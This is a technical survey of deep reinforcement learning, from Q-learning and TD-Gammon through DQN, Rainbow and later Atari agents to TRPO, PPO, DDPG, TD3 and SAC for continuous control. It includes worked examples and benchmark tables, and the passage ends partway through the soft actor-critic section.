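# Deep reinforcement-learning agents: from Atari to AlphaZero, MuZero and after

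## Learning from reward: ideas in place by 2013

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right move. It tries an action, receives a number that measures how well things are going, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the program learns using a neural network with many layers. Since 2013, such programs have beaten people at Atari video games, Go, chess, poker and several other games. Most of the ideas behind them are older, some by decades.

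### Rewards, returns and values

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent receives the environment's current state *s* (or an observation, such as a screen image, that may show only part of the state). The agent then picks an action *a*, and the environment returns a reward *r*, which is a single number, and a new state *s′*. In chess, the reward could be 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other move. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

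A good policy is one that earns a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows its policy from there. Reward and value often differ. In chess, for example, giving up a piece earns no immediate reward but may lead to a won position. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience and revise those estimates as it learns more. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) called the central role of value estimation arguably the most important lesson of six decades of research.

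V alone is not enough to choose an action, because it does not specify which action leads to which state. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. An agent with a good Q-function only needs to take the available action with the highest Q-value.

### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

Write Q⋆ for the Q-function of the best possible policy. It satisfies a condition named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives in this form:

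Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward and E is the average over the states *s′* that may come next. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The equation breaks one long problem into many short ones, since each value depends only on values one step later.

Q-learning turns the equation into a learning rule. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates, and after every step it moves one of them a little towards what the equation demands:

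Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the old estimate is 2.0, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 3, and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. This is 1.7 more than the old estimate, and a tenth of that is 0.17, so the new estimate is 2.17.

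The 3 in this calculation is itself an estimate, and perhaps a bad one. Updating one guess towards a target that contains another guess is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the game ends and use the actual return. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from each step as it happens, and in many problems it learns much faster that way. The wider family of methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions is called temporal-difference learning.

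Q-learning is also off-policy: it can learn about one policy from experience that another produced, because its target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, whether or not the agent takes that action. An on-policy method learns only from what its current policy does. SARSA is the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning. If the agent's next action in the example above has an estimated value of only 1, SARSA's target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the estimate drops slightly, to 1.99, where Q-learning raised it to 2.17. Off-policy methods can reuse old experience or learn from human demonstrations, which is especially useful when new experience is hard to collect.

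### Adjusting the policy directly

Another family of methods treats the policy itself as the thing to improve. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy (the weights, if the policy is a neural network) and J(θ) for the return it earns on average. For games that end, and without discounting, the basic policy gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

where Gₜ is the return from step *t* onwards. The agent plays, then shifts θ so as to make each action it took more probable in proportion to the return that followed. Actions that tend to precede high returns gain at the expense of the others. No step in this requires finding the highest-valued action, so the method also suits continuous actions such as the torque on a robot's joint, where there are infinitely many options to compare.

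Basic policy-gradient methods learn from a noisy signal. A good move in a game that the agent later loses through bad luck gets the same low return as the blunders around it. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by learning a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). These methods score each move by how the return compares with what the critic predicted from that state. If the critic predicted a high return from an excellent position, an ordinary return counts against the moves made from there.

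The methods described so far are model-free, meaning that the agent never predicts what an action will lead to. A model-based agent makes such predictions, using either the rules of the game or a model it has learned, and can try out moves in its model before making one. As Murphy notes, model-free methods may need a very large number of interactions to find a good policy, and learning a model is one way to reduce that number. But the model has to be reasonably accurate to be useful, and in some problems building it is the main difficulty.

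These agents must also decide when to try something other than what has worked so far. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover a better one, but constant experimenting loses reward. The usual remedy is the crude ε-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent picks the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time, whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration, which makes the probabilities depend on the estimates, would pick that action about 45% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. Neither rule directs the agent towards parts of the environment it has not yet seen.

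### TD-Gammon

For a small game, the value function can be a table. Sutton and Barto describe a tic-tac-toe player that stores an estimated chance of winning for every position, starts the undecided ones at 0.5, and after a move shifts the earlier position's estimate towards the later one's. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, too many for any program to visit more than a tiny fraction. A backgammon program therefore needs function approximation, a formula with adjustable weights, so that learning from one position also changes its estimates for similar ones.

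A program that learns a game by playing it also needs opponents. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had his checkers program play against another version of itself and adjust its evaluation of positions after each move. This method, called self-play, provides an endless supply of games against an opponent of roughly the right strength. Good amateurs described Samuel's program as "tricky but beatable", but long stretches of self-play sometimes made it worse. Samuel gave it no reward for winning, so nothing tied its evaluations firmly to the outcome of games.

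Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, supplied that link. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) described a neural network that learned backgammon from the outcomes of games against itself. The program became known as TD-Gammon. The network took in a board position and estimated the game's result. The program chose moves for both sides by scoring every position it could legally reach with the dice roll and taking the best. After each move, a temporal-difference rule adjusted the weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one. At the end of the game, the rule used the actual result in place of a new estimate.

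TD-Gammon started with random weights, so it played randomly at first. Tesauro (1995) recalled in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that early games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed enemy pieces. One version was given only the raw board position. After 200,000 games (300,000 in Sutton and Barto's account), it was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-made features and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

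Tesauro then gave the self-taught network Neurogammon's features as well, and it pulled far ahead of every earlier program. Later versions added a short look-ahead search when choosing moves. Sutton and Barto list the results against leading human players:

| Version | Games of self-play | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | lost by 13 points over 51 games |
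| 2.0 | 800,000 | various grandmasters | lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | lost by 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | won by 6 points over 20 games |

These matches were short and backgammon depends partly on dice, so a difference of a few points proves little by itself. Experts' judgments are stronger evidence. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games and concluded that "its positional judgment is far better than mine". Top players also changed how they opened. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain first rolls with a bold move called slotting. After TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a quieter move, slotting almost vanished from tournaments.

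### Why the success did not seem likely to spread

Tesauro gave several reasons to think that backgammon was unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The dice push play into new positions, so the agent explores even without a deliberate exploration strategy. They also help ensure that even random play eventually ends and produces a reward, whereas a random chess player might shuffle pieces back and forth. Small changes to a backgammon position mostly cause small changes in the chance of winning, which makes the value function smooth and easier to fit. A simple weighted sum of board features already plays better than a human beginner, a useful first step that Tesauro doubted chess or Go would offer. Early experiments in those games were encouraging, but none matched TD-Gammon's success.

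During the 1990s, several researchers constructed small problems in which temporal-difference learning produces estimates that grow without bound. Sutton and Barto trace this danger to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, which they call the deadly triad.

Their simplest illustration has two states and one weight, *w*. The estimated value of the first state is *w* and that of the second is 2*w*. The first state always leads to the second, with a reward of 0. Suppose that no reward ever follows, so the correct value of *w* is 0, and start from *w* = 10 with a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first state's estimate is 10 and its target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the update raises *w* by a tenth of the difference, to 10.8. But the second state shares the weight, so its estimate also rises, from 20 to 21.6, and the target becomes 19.44. The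 gap between estimate and target has grown from 8 to 8.64. Each further update multiplies *w* by 1.08, and after a hundred updates *w* is about 22,000. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but does not stop it.

All three ingredients are necessary. If a table replaced the shared weight, raising the first estimate would not change the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is 0. If the agent learned on-policy, it would also learn from what happens after the second state, where the predicted reward does not arrive, and those updates would bring *w* back down. Off-policy data can contain the first transition many times and the corrective one almost never.

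TD-Gammon combined a neural network with bootstrapping, but it learned on-policy, from the moves it chose itself. Q-learning with a neural network combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out, the deep Q-network later used the same combination for Atari games. Each of the three is hard to give up, because large problems require function approximation, bootstrapping greatly reduces the data and computation needed, and off-policy learning lets an agent reuse experience. The theory established that divergence can happen, not that it usually does. Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent's behaviour stayed close to the policy it was learning about, though nobody had proved that it could not.

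Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that, before 2013, games researchers also widely regarded neural networks as too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, a view that several students' theses had confirmed. Even TD-Gammon had needed hand-made features to improve from the level of the best programs to that of the best human players.

### A common test: the Arcade Learning Environment

The field also lacked a varied set of problems that its own researchers had not designed. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) introduced a free software layer over an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. An agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is normally the change in the game's score. The console runs at 60 frames per second,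 but the emulator could run at up to 6,000, so an agent could gather experience up to a hundred times faster than a human player.

To discourage tailoring methods to particular games, the platform's rules called for researchers to tune a method on a few games and then run it unchanged on others. Bellemare and colleagues tuned on five games and tested on 50. Their learning agents used SARSA with linear function approximation on several sets of hand-designed features, and in 40 of the 55 games they beat simple baselines such as random play or holding down one button. They made little progress in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that requires a long series of correct moves before any reward. Search methods that used the emulator as a perfect model of the game did better than any of the learners or baselines in 49 games. In Asterix, the best search method scored 290,700, compared with 987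 for the best learner.

A thousand points may be superb in one game and dismal in another, so comparing agents across games requires a common scale. Bellemare and colleagues proposed subtracting a low reference score and dividing by the distance between a low and a high reference. The human-normalised score, which became the standard yardstick, takes random play as the low reference and a human player as the high one:

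human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On this scale, random play scores 0% and the reference human 100%. In the game H.E.R.O., random play earned 712 points, the human 6,087 and the best learner 6,459, which gives the learner a score of 107%.

The result depends heavily on who the human is. The 2012 work used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and its human scores were meant only as a rough guide. In Boxing, the beginner did slightly worse than random play (−2 against −1), so the formula would give the best learner, which scored 44 points, a score of −4,500%. Later work used a professional games tester, which avoids such absurd results, but "human level" still means the level of one person after limited practice. Averaging over many games can also mislead because a few enormous scores can dominate the average, so the median is safer. Laboratories also came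 to train and test their agents differently. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that evaluation methods varied so much that two published scores for the same game were not necessarily comparable.

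## Deep Q-networks and Atari, from 2013

The Atari learners that Bellemare and colleagues tested in 2012 relied on hand-designed features to interpret the screen. A year later, researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google soon bought, had a neural network learn its own features. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described an agent that received only the screen image, the score, a signal that the game had ended and the list of available actions. The researchers named it the deep Q-network, or DQN, because it is Q-learning with a deep network in place of the table of Q-values. The better-known version appeared in *Nature* in 2015, with a larger network, much longer training and another technique to stabilize learning.

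### How a DQN learns

DQN's input is a stack of the last four screens the agent has seen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and a stack shows both. The stack passes through convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns all over the image, and then through a fully connected layer that combines their outputs. The network outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action. Some earlier designs took the action as an input along with the state, so they needed a separate pass for every action, whereas DQN computes all its Q-values, up to 18, in one pass.

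The agent follows the ε-greedy rule. At first ε is 1, so every move is random, and ε falls to 0.1 over the first million frames. The agent repeats each chosen action for four frames, which lets it play about four times as many games with the same amount of computation. Mnih and colleagues cut this to three frames for Space Invaders, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible when the agent saw only every fourth frame.

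Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

The quantity in the outer brackets is the Q-learning error, which is the target minus the current estimate. The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, which was added in 2015. The 2013 algorithm used the current weights for both the target and the estimate.

The average E is taken over a replay memory. After every step, the agent stores its observation, action, reward and next observation, keeping roughly the last million of these records. For each update it draws 32 of them at random. Without this random sampling, the network would learn from long runs of nearly identical frames, each pushing the weights in much the same direction. It could also fall into a feedback loop. If moving left currently looks best, most new experience comes from the left side of the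 screen, and the network learns about little else. Replay mixes in experience from many earlier policies, and each record can be used in many updates. Because the records come from earlier policies, the agent has to learn off-policy, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the 2015 agent's performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's researchers disabled replay.

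The target network keeps the targets from shifting with every update. In the two-state example of the previous section, every update raised the estimate and, through the shared weight, the target as well. The 2015 agent computes its targets with a separate copy of the network, whose weights stay fixed for 10,000 steps and are then replaced with the current ones. This slows the runaway growth but does not remove its cause. In the two-state example, *w* would climb from 10 to 18 and stay there until the next copy, which would raise the target to 32.4.

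Some Atari games award points one at a time and others by the thousand, so a learning rate that suits one game could ruin training on another. DQN therefore clips rewards during training, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This allows one learning rate to work for all the games, but the agent cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones.

None of this guarantees that learning will converge, as Mnih and colleagues acknowledged. They saw no divergence in any of their experiments, however.

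### Seven games, then 49

The 2013 agent trained separately on seven games, for 10 million frames each, with the same network architecture and almost identical settings. The human scores are medians after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN (2013) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
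| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier linear learners in every game, and it beat the human player in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. An evolutionary method scored higher than DQN in Space Invaders, although that score came from its single best game, played with a fixed sequence of moves. DQN's human-normalised scores ranged from 560% in Breakout down to 6% in Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues attributed its weak results in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for long-term strategies.

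The *Nature* version used the same settings for all 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that it beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in over half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks and knock them out from the back. Its Seaquest score tripled to 5,286, but the target network doesn't account for all of that gain, since the agent also trained for 200 million frames, 20 times as many as before.

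Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give the 2015 agent's median as 93.5% and its mean as 241%. The mean is so much higher partly because DQN scored 1,708% in Boxing, where the human tester had beaten random play by only 4.2 points. At the other end of the list are games where it learned next to nothing:

| Game | DQN (2015) | Human tester | Human-normalised |
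|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0% |
| Private Eye | 1,788 | 69,571 | 2.5% |
| Gravitar | 307 | 2,672 | 5.4% |
| Frostbite | 328 | 4,335 | 6.2% |
| Asteroids | 1,629 | 13,157 | 7.3% |

In Montezuma's Revenge, occasional random moves almost never lead to a first reward. When DeepMind (2020) announced its Agent57 system, it listed the game among the few at which every earlier deep reinforcement-learning agent had failed.

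DQN's 93.5% median also depends on how the test games begin. Atari games are deterministic and start the same way every time, so an agent might partly memorise a sequence of moves. The standard test starts with up to 30 idle actions to vary the position a little. When games began from positions a human expert had reached, the median fell to 47.5%. Those games could also last 30 minutes rather than the standard five, so memorisation may not account for the whole drop.

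### Six repairs

Researchers had known since the 1990s that the "max" in the Q-learning target tends to make estimates too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and the network's estimates are 4 and 6. The estimates are right on average, but the maximum is 6. With errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average overestimate is a third of a point for two actions and 0.89 for 18. Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to earlier states. If every value rose equally, the agent's choices would not change, but in practice some rise more than others. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that the problem was common in DQN and hurt the agent's performance. The agent overestimated in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply.

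Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to value it. Van Hasselt and colleagues already had a second set in the target network, so their Double DQN changes only the target:

r + γ · Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

With DQN's own settings, Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, and the score on Asterix from 70% to 180%. It was much more stable even though it still contains the whole deadly triad, so van Hasselt and colleagues attributed the instability they had seen more to overestimation than to the triad itself. Double DQN only partly fixes overestimation, because its target network is an old copy of the network whose action choices it evaluates. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explicitly trained two Q-functions and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57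 games.

DQN draws memories uniformly for the agent to learn from, although most contain nothing new. Prioritised replay draws each memory with a probability proportional to |error|^ω, where the error is the gap between target and estimate when the agent last used that memory. At ω = 0.5, a memory with four times the error is drawn twice as often. The weakness of this rule is that purely random outcomes keep producing errors after the agent has learned all it can about them.

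In many situations, the choice of action hardly matters. A standard DQN must still learn a separate value for each one. A duelling network splits into two branches, one estimating the value V of the state and the other the advantage A of each action, and recombines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

If a state's value V is 10 and its three actions have advantages of 1, 0 and −1, their Q-values are 11, 10 and 9. What the agent learns about V from one action also improves its estimates for the other two.

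One-step targets also spread news slowly. If a reward comes on the third of three moves, ordinary Q-learning needs at least three updates, in the right order, to carry it back to the first. A three-step target does it in one:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ · max over a′ of Q(s₃, a′)

A multi-step target depends less on the network's own estimates, which are poor early in training, but the sum of several actual rewards is noisier than a single reward. The rewards also reflect the moves the agent made at the time, which may differ from the ones it would make now.

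Distributional learning predicts the probabilities of different returns instead of only the expected return. It can therefore distinguish a certain return of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, which have the same Q-value. The version in Rainbow, the combined agent described below, assigns probabilities to 51 possible returns spaced evenly between −10 and 10. To build a target, it takes the forecast for the next state, multiplies each return by the discount factor, adds the reward and reassigns the probabilities to the original 51 values. The agent still chooses the action with the highest average return, regardless of how much the returns vary.

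Noisy networks replace the ε-greedy rule, which explores at the same rate in every state. They add random noise to their weights and learn how large the noise on each weight should be. The network can learn to suppress the noise in familiar situations while it continues to explore in others.

### Rainbow and its ablation

Since each repair addressed a different fault, DeepMind researchers tried all six at once. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, tested the combined agent on 57 games. These are the median human-normalised scores:

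| Agent | Standard starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
| Prioritised replay with double Q-learning | 140% | 128% |
| Duelling network with double Q-learning | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

DQN's medians here can't be compared with the earlier ones, which covered only 49 games. Rainbow reached DQN's final level after 7 million frames and passed the best of the other agents after 44 million. A full run of 200 million frames took about ten days on one graphics processor (GPU).

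Hessel and colleagues then removed one component at a time, a procedure called ablation. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets lowered performance most, and the full agent beat each of these reduced versions in 53 of 57 games. Without distributional learning, the agent matched the full agent for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind, mainly in games where it was already near or above human level. Removing noisy networks lowered the median score, though results varied by game, falling sharply in several and rising slightly in others.

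Removing the duelling network or double Q-learning from Rainbow made little difference to the median score. The result for double Q-learning was surprising, because it had improved plain DQN so much. Hessel and colleagues suspected that the distributional component was the reason. It cannot represent a return above 10, and actual returns were often higher, so Rainbow tended to underestimate returns and double Q-learning had less overestimation to correct. An ablation measures what a component adds to one combination, and the same component may add much more or less to another agent.

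### Later revisions

*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that the full set of Rainbow experiments took 34,200 hours of GPU time. The paper's own agent adds six further changes to Rainbow, including a deeper network, a more flexible forecast of returns and 64 copies of the game running in parallel. It trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC, compared with 35 hours for Rainbow. Its interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of the scores, is 7.4 times the human level on 60 games, while Rainbow's is 1.9. It matched or beat the human reference in 52 games. The deeper network contributed most. In a five-game test, Rainbow with that network alone scored 6.3 and the complete agent 7.7, so much of Rainbow's apparent limit came from DQN's small 2015 network rather than from the Rainbow algorithm.

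Replay and the target network later proved unnecessary in some settings. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed both in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. Their agent, PQN, plays many copies of a game at once and learns from the moves as they come in. The copies are at different points in the game, so their frames are varied without shuffling.

PQN replaces the target network with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. In the two-state example, *w* kept growing because the second state's value was always double the first's. If rescaling made the two values equal, the target would be 0.9 × 10 = 9, below the estimate of 10, and *w* would shrink towards its correct value of 0. Gallici and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with layer normalisation and a mild penalty on large weights converges, even with off-policy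 data.

PQN matched Rainbow's median score about 50 times faster, though it used somewhat more frames. It reached human level in 40 of 57 games and did worst in games where exploration is hard, because it still relies on ε-greedy moves. Adding a replay memory of a million records did not change its final performance but made training take about six times as long.

A robot cannot easily run many copies of its world. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that watches an Atari screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. Its learning algorithm still uses a replay memory, a target network and multi-step targets.

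For simulated games, the remaining bottleneck was the emulator, which runs on CPUs while the network runs on a GPU. In 2026, two rewrites with similar names moved the games onto the GPU as well. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) introduced JAXTARI, which reproduces the console itself. It matches the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly in all 64 games checked, and runs about 3 million steps of Pong per second on one GPU.

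In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the Atari games instead of the console. An agent can train for 100 million steps on one of these versions in under an hour from pixels, or in under 17 minutes from a list of the objects on screen. Researchers can also change a game's rules or graphics with a few lines of code, and agents trained on the originals usually did worse on the altered versions. JAXtari covers just over 45 games. Small differences in timing or collisions may remain, so its scores are not interchangeable with those from the original emulator.

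## Policy gradients and continuous control, from 2015

A DQN picks the action with the highest of at most 18 Q-values, but a robot's motor accepts any torque within its range, so there is no list of actions to compare. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) considered allowing only a few settings per joint. An arm with seven joints and three settings for each has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and with ten settings it would have ten million. Splitting torques into separate settings also discards the information that similar torques have similar effects. An agent could instead search the continuous range for the torque with the highest Q-value, but repeating the search at every step is too slow with a large network.

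Policy-gradient methods don't need to search for the action with the highest Q-value. Another option is to keep the Q-function and train a second network to output actions with high Q-values. Researchers developed both approaches mainly in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent typically observes the positions and velocities of a body's joints and sets their torques.

### TRPO and PPO: limiting each update

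A policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the policy but not how far to change it. The size of the change matters more than in ordinary machine learning because the policy produces its own training data. If an update moves a walking robot's policy too far in the wrong direction, the robot may fall immediately in every later attempt, so its new training data will contain only falls.

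Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the damage. Let L be the return that a new policy would earn if it met the same situations as the old one, which the agent can estimate from data it already has. The new policy will meet somewhat different situations, but its true return J satisfies

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · D, where C = 4γA / (1 − γ)²

D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are the same. An action's advantage is the difference between its value and the average value of its state, and A is the size of the largest advantage. If the agent maximises the right-hand side of the inequality, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one. But with γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600, so each update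 can barely change the policy.

Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence, set to 0.01 in the locomotion experiments. For a policy that draws a single joint's torque from a bell curve of fixed width, this limit allows the centre to move by about 14% of the standard deviation per update. TRPO loses the strict guarantee, but its returns still tended to rise steadily in practice.

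TRPO learned gaits for a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker from a reward mainly for forward speed. An older method that penalised policy changes with a fixed weight never got the hopper or walker to move forward. TRPO also learned to play seven Atari games from screen images. One version beat the 2013 DQN in four of them, mostly by small margins, but scored 10.8 in Breakout against DQN's 168. These results came from a single run per game.

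Enforcing TRPO's limit takes a complicated calculation, and the method does not work with networks that share weights between the policy and the value function. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a change to the objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises

L(θ) = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ) ]

Here ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A is the estimated advantage of that action. The clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest limit, and c is usually 0.2.

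Suppose an action had a probability of 0.2, the update has raised it to 0.3, and the advantage is +1. The ratio is 1.5, so the first term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The objective takes the smaller value, 1.2. Raising the probability further would leave it at 1.2, so this action no longer pushes the policy in that direction. If the advantage is −1 instead, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The objective takes −1.5, and lowering the probability still improves it. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the probability too far, but keeps the incentive to reverse a change in the wrong direction. The ratio can still move past the clipping limit, because updates for other situations change the same weights.

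PPO usually estimates the advantage by adding up the critic's errors, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), from the current step onward, multiplying each successive error by a further factor of γλ. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the first error and depends heavily on the critic, while raising λ to 1 makes it use all the remaining rewards in the recorded stretch of play, which are noisier. Several copies of the agent gather experience, and PPO makes several training passes over it before discarding it and collecting more.

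On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues rescaled scores so that random play was 0 and the best result was 1. PPO with clipping at c = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random play, mostly because of a very poor result on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned quickly and had the best average score over the whole of training in 30, but by the end of training an off-policy algorithm called ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

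Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was simple to program, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular on-policy algorithms. OpenAI used it to train its Dota 2 team. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective.

### DDPG, TD3 and SAC: reusing old experience

Throwing away experience after a few passes is wasteful, especially on a robot. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the method that Lillicrap and colleagues proposed, keeps DQN's replay memory and learns off-policy. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), as in DQN. Its actor is a network μ that outputs one action for each state, and it learns from the slope of the critic:

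∇J(θ) ≈ E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s; θ) ], with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s; θ)

If the critic estimates that slightly more torque at the knee would raise the return, training adjusts the actor's weights to produce more torque there. The actor thus learns to approximate DQN's choice of the highest-valued action, so the agent never has to search for that action.

DDPG also uses target networks, but it moves their weights a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at every update instead of copying them every few thousand steps. For exploration, it adds random noise to the actor's output. The noise changes gradually, so a random push lasts long enough to move a heavy limb. Lillicrap and colleagues used the same settings to train agents on more than 20 simulated tasks. In some runs, the agent beat a planning program that had full access to the simulator's physics, even when the agent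 saw only images. In a car-racing game, however, the agent learned to complete a lap in some runs but learned nothing sensible in others.

One reason for this unreliability is overestimation, which had already affected DQN. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are high only by mistake. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that Double DQN's remedy hardly helps here, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks make nearly the same errors.

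Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

target = r + γ · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

TD3 uses the lower of its two critics' estimates in the target, so if they estimate 10 and 7, it uses 7. This may be too low, but the actor tends to avoid actions with low estimates, so an underestimate spreads less than an overestimate. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' estimates can settle. It adds a little noise to the next action, a′, in the target so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow, mistaken peak in the critics' estimates.

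The table gives the best average return reached within a million steps, over ten runs. "DDPG, retuned" has TD3's network and settings but not its new mechanisms. SAC is described below.

| Task | DDPG | DDPG, retuned | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,306 | 8,577 | 1,795 | 2,347 | 9,637 |
| Hopper | 2,020 | 1,860 | 2,165 | 2,997 | 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 3,098 | 3,318 | 1,284 | 4,683 |
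| Ant | 1,005 | 889 | 1,083 | 655 | 4,372 |

Most of TD3's gain over DDPG on HalfCheetah came from retuning. On Ant, a four-legged body, the twin critics were essential. When Fujimoto and colleagues stopped taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates, the average return on Ant at the end of training fell from 4,185 to 850, while on HalfCheetah it rose slightly.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps the policy random instead of adding noise to a fixed action. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, added an entropy bonus to the reward:

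J(π) = Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

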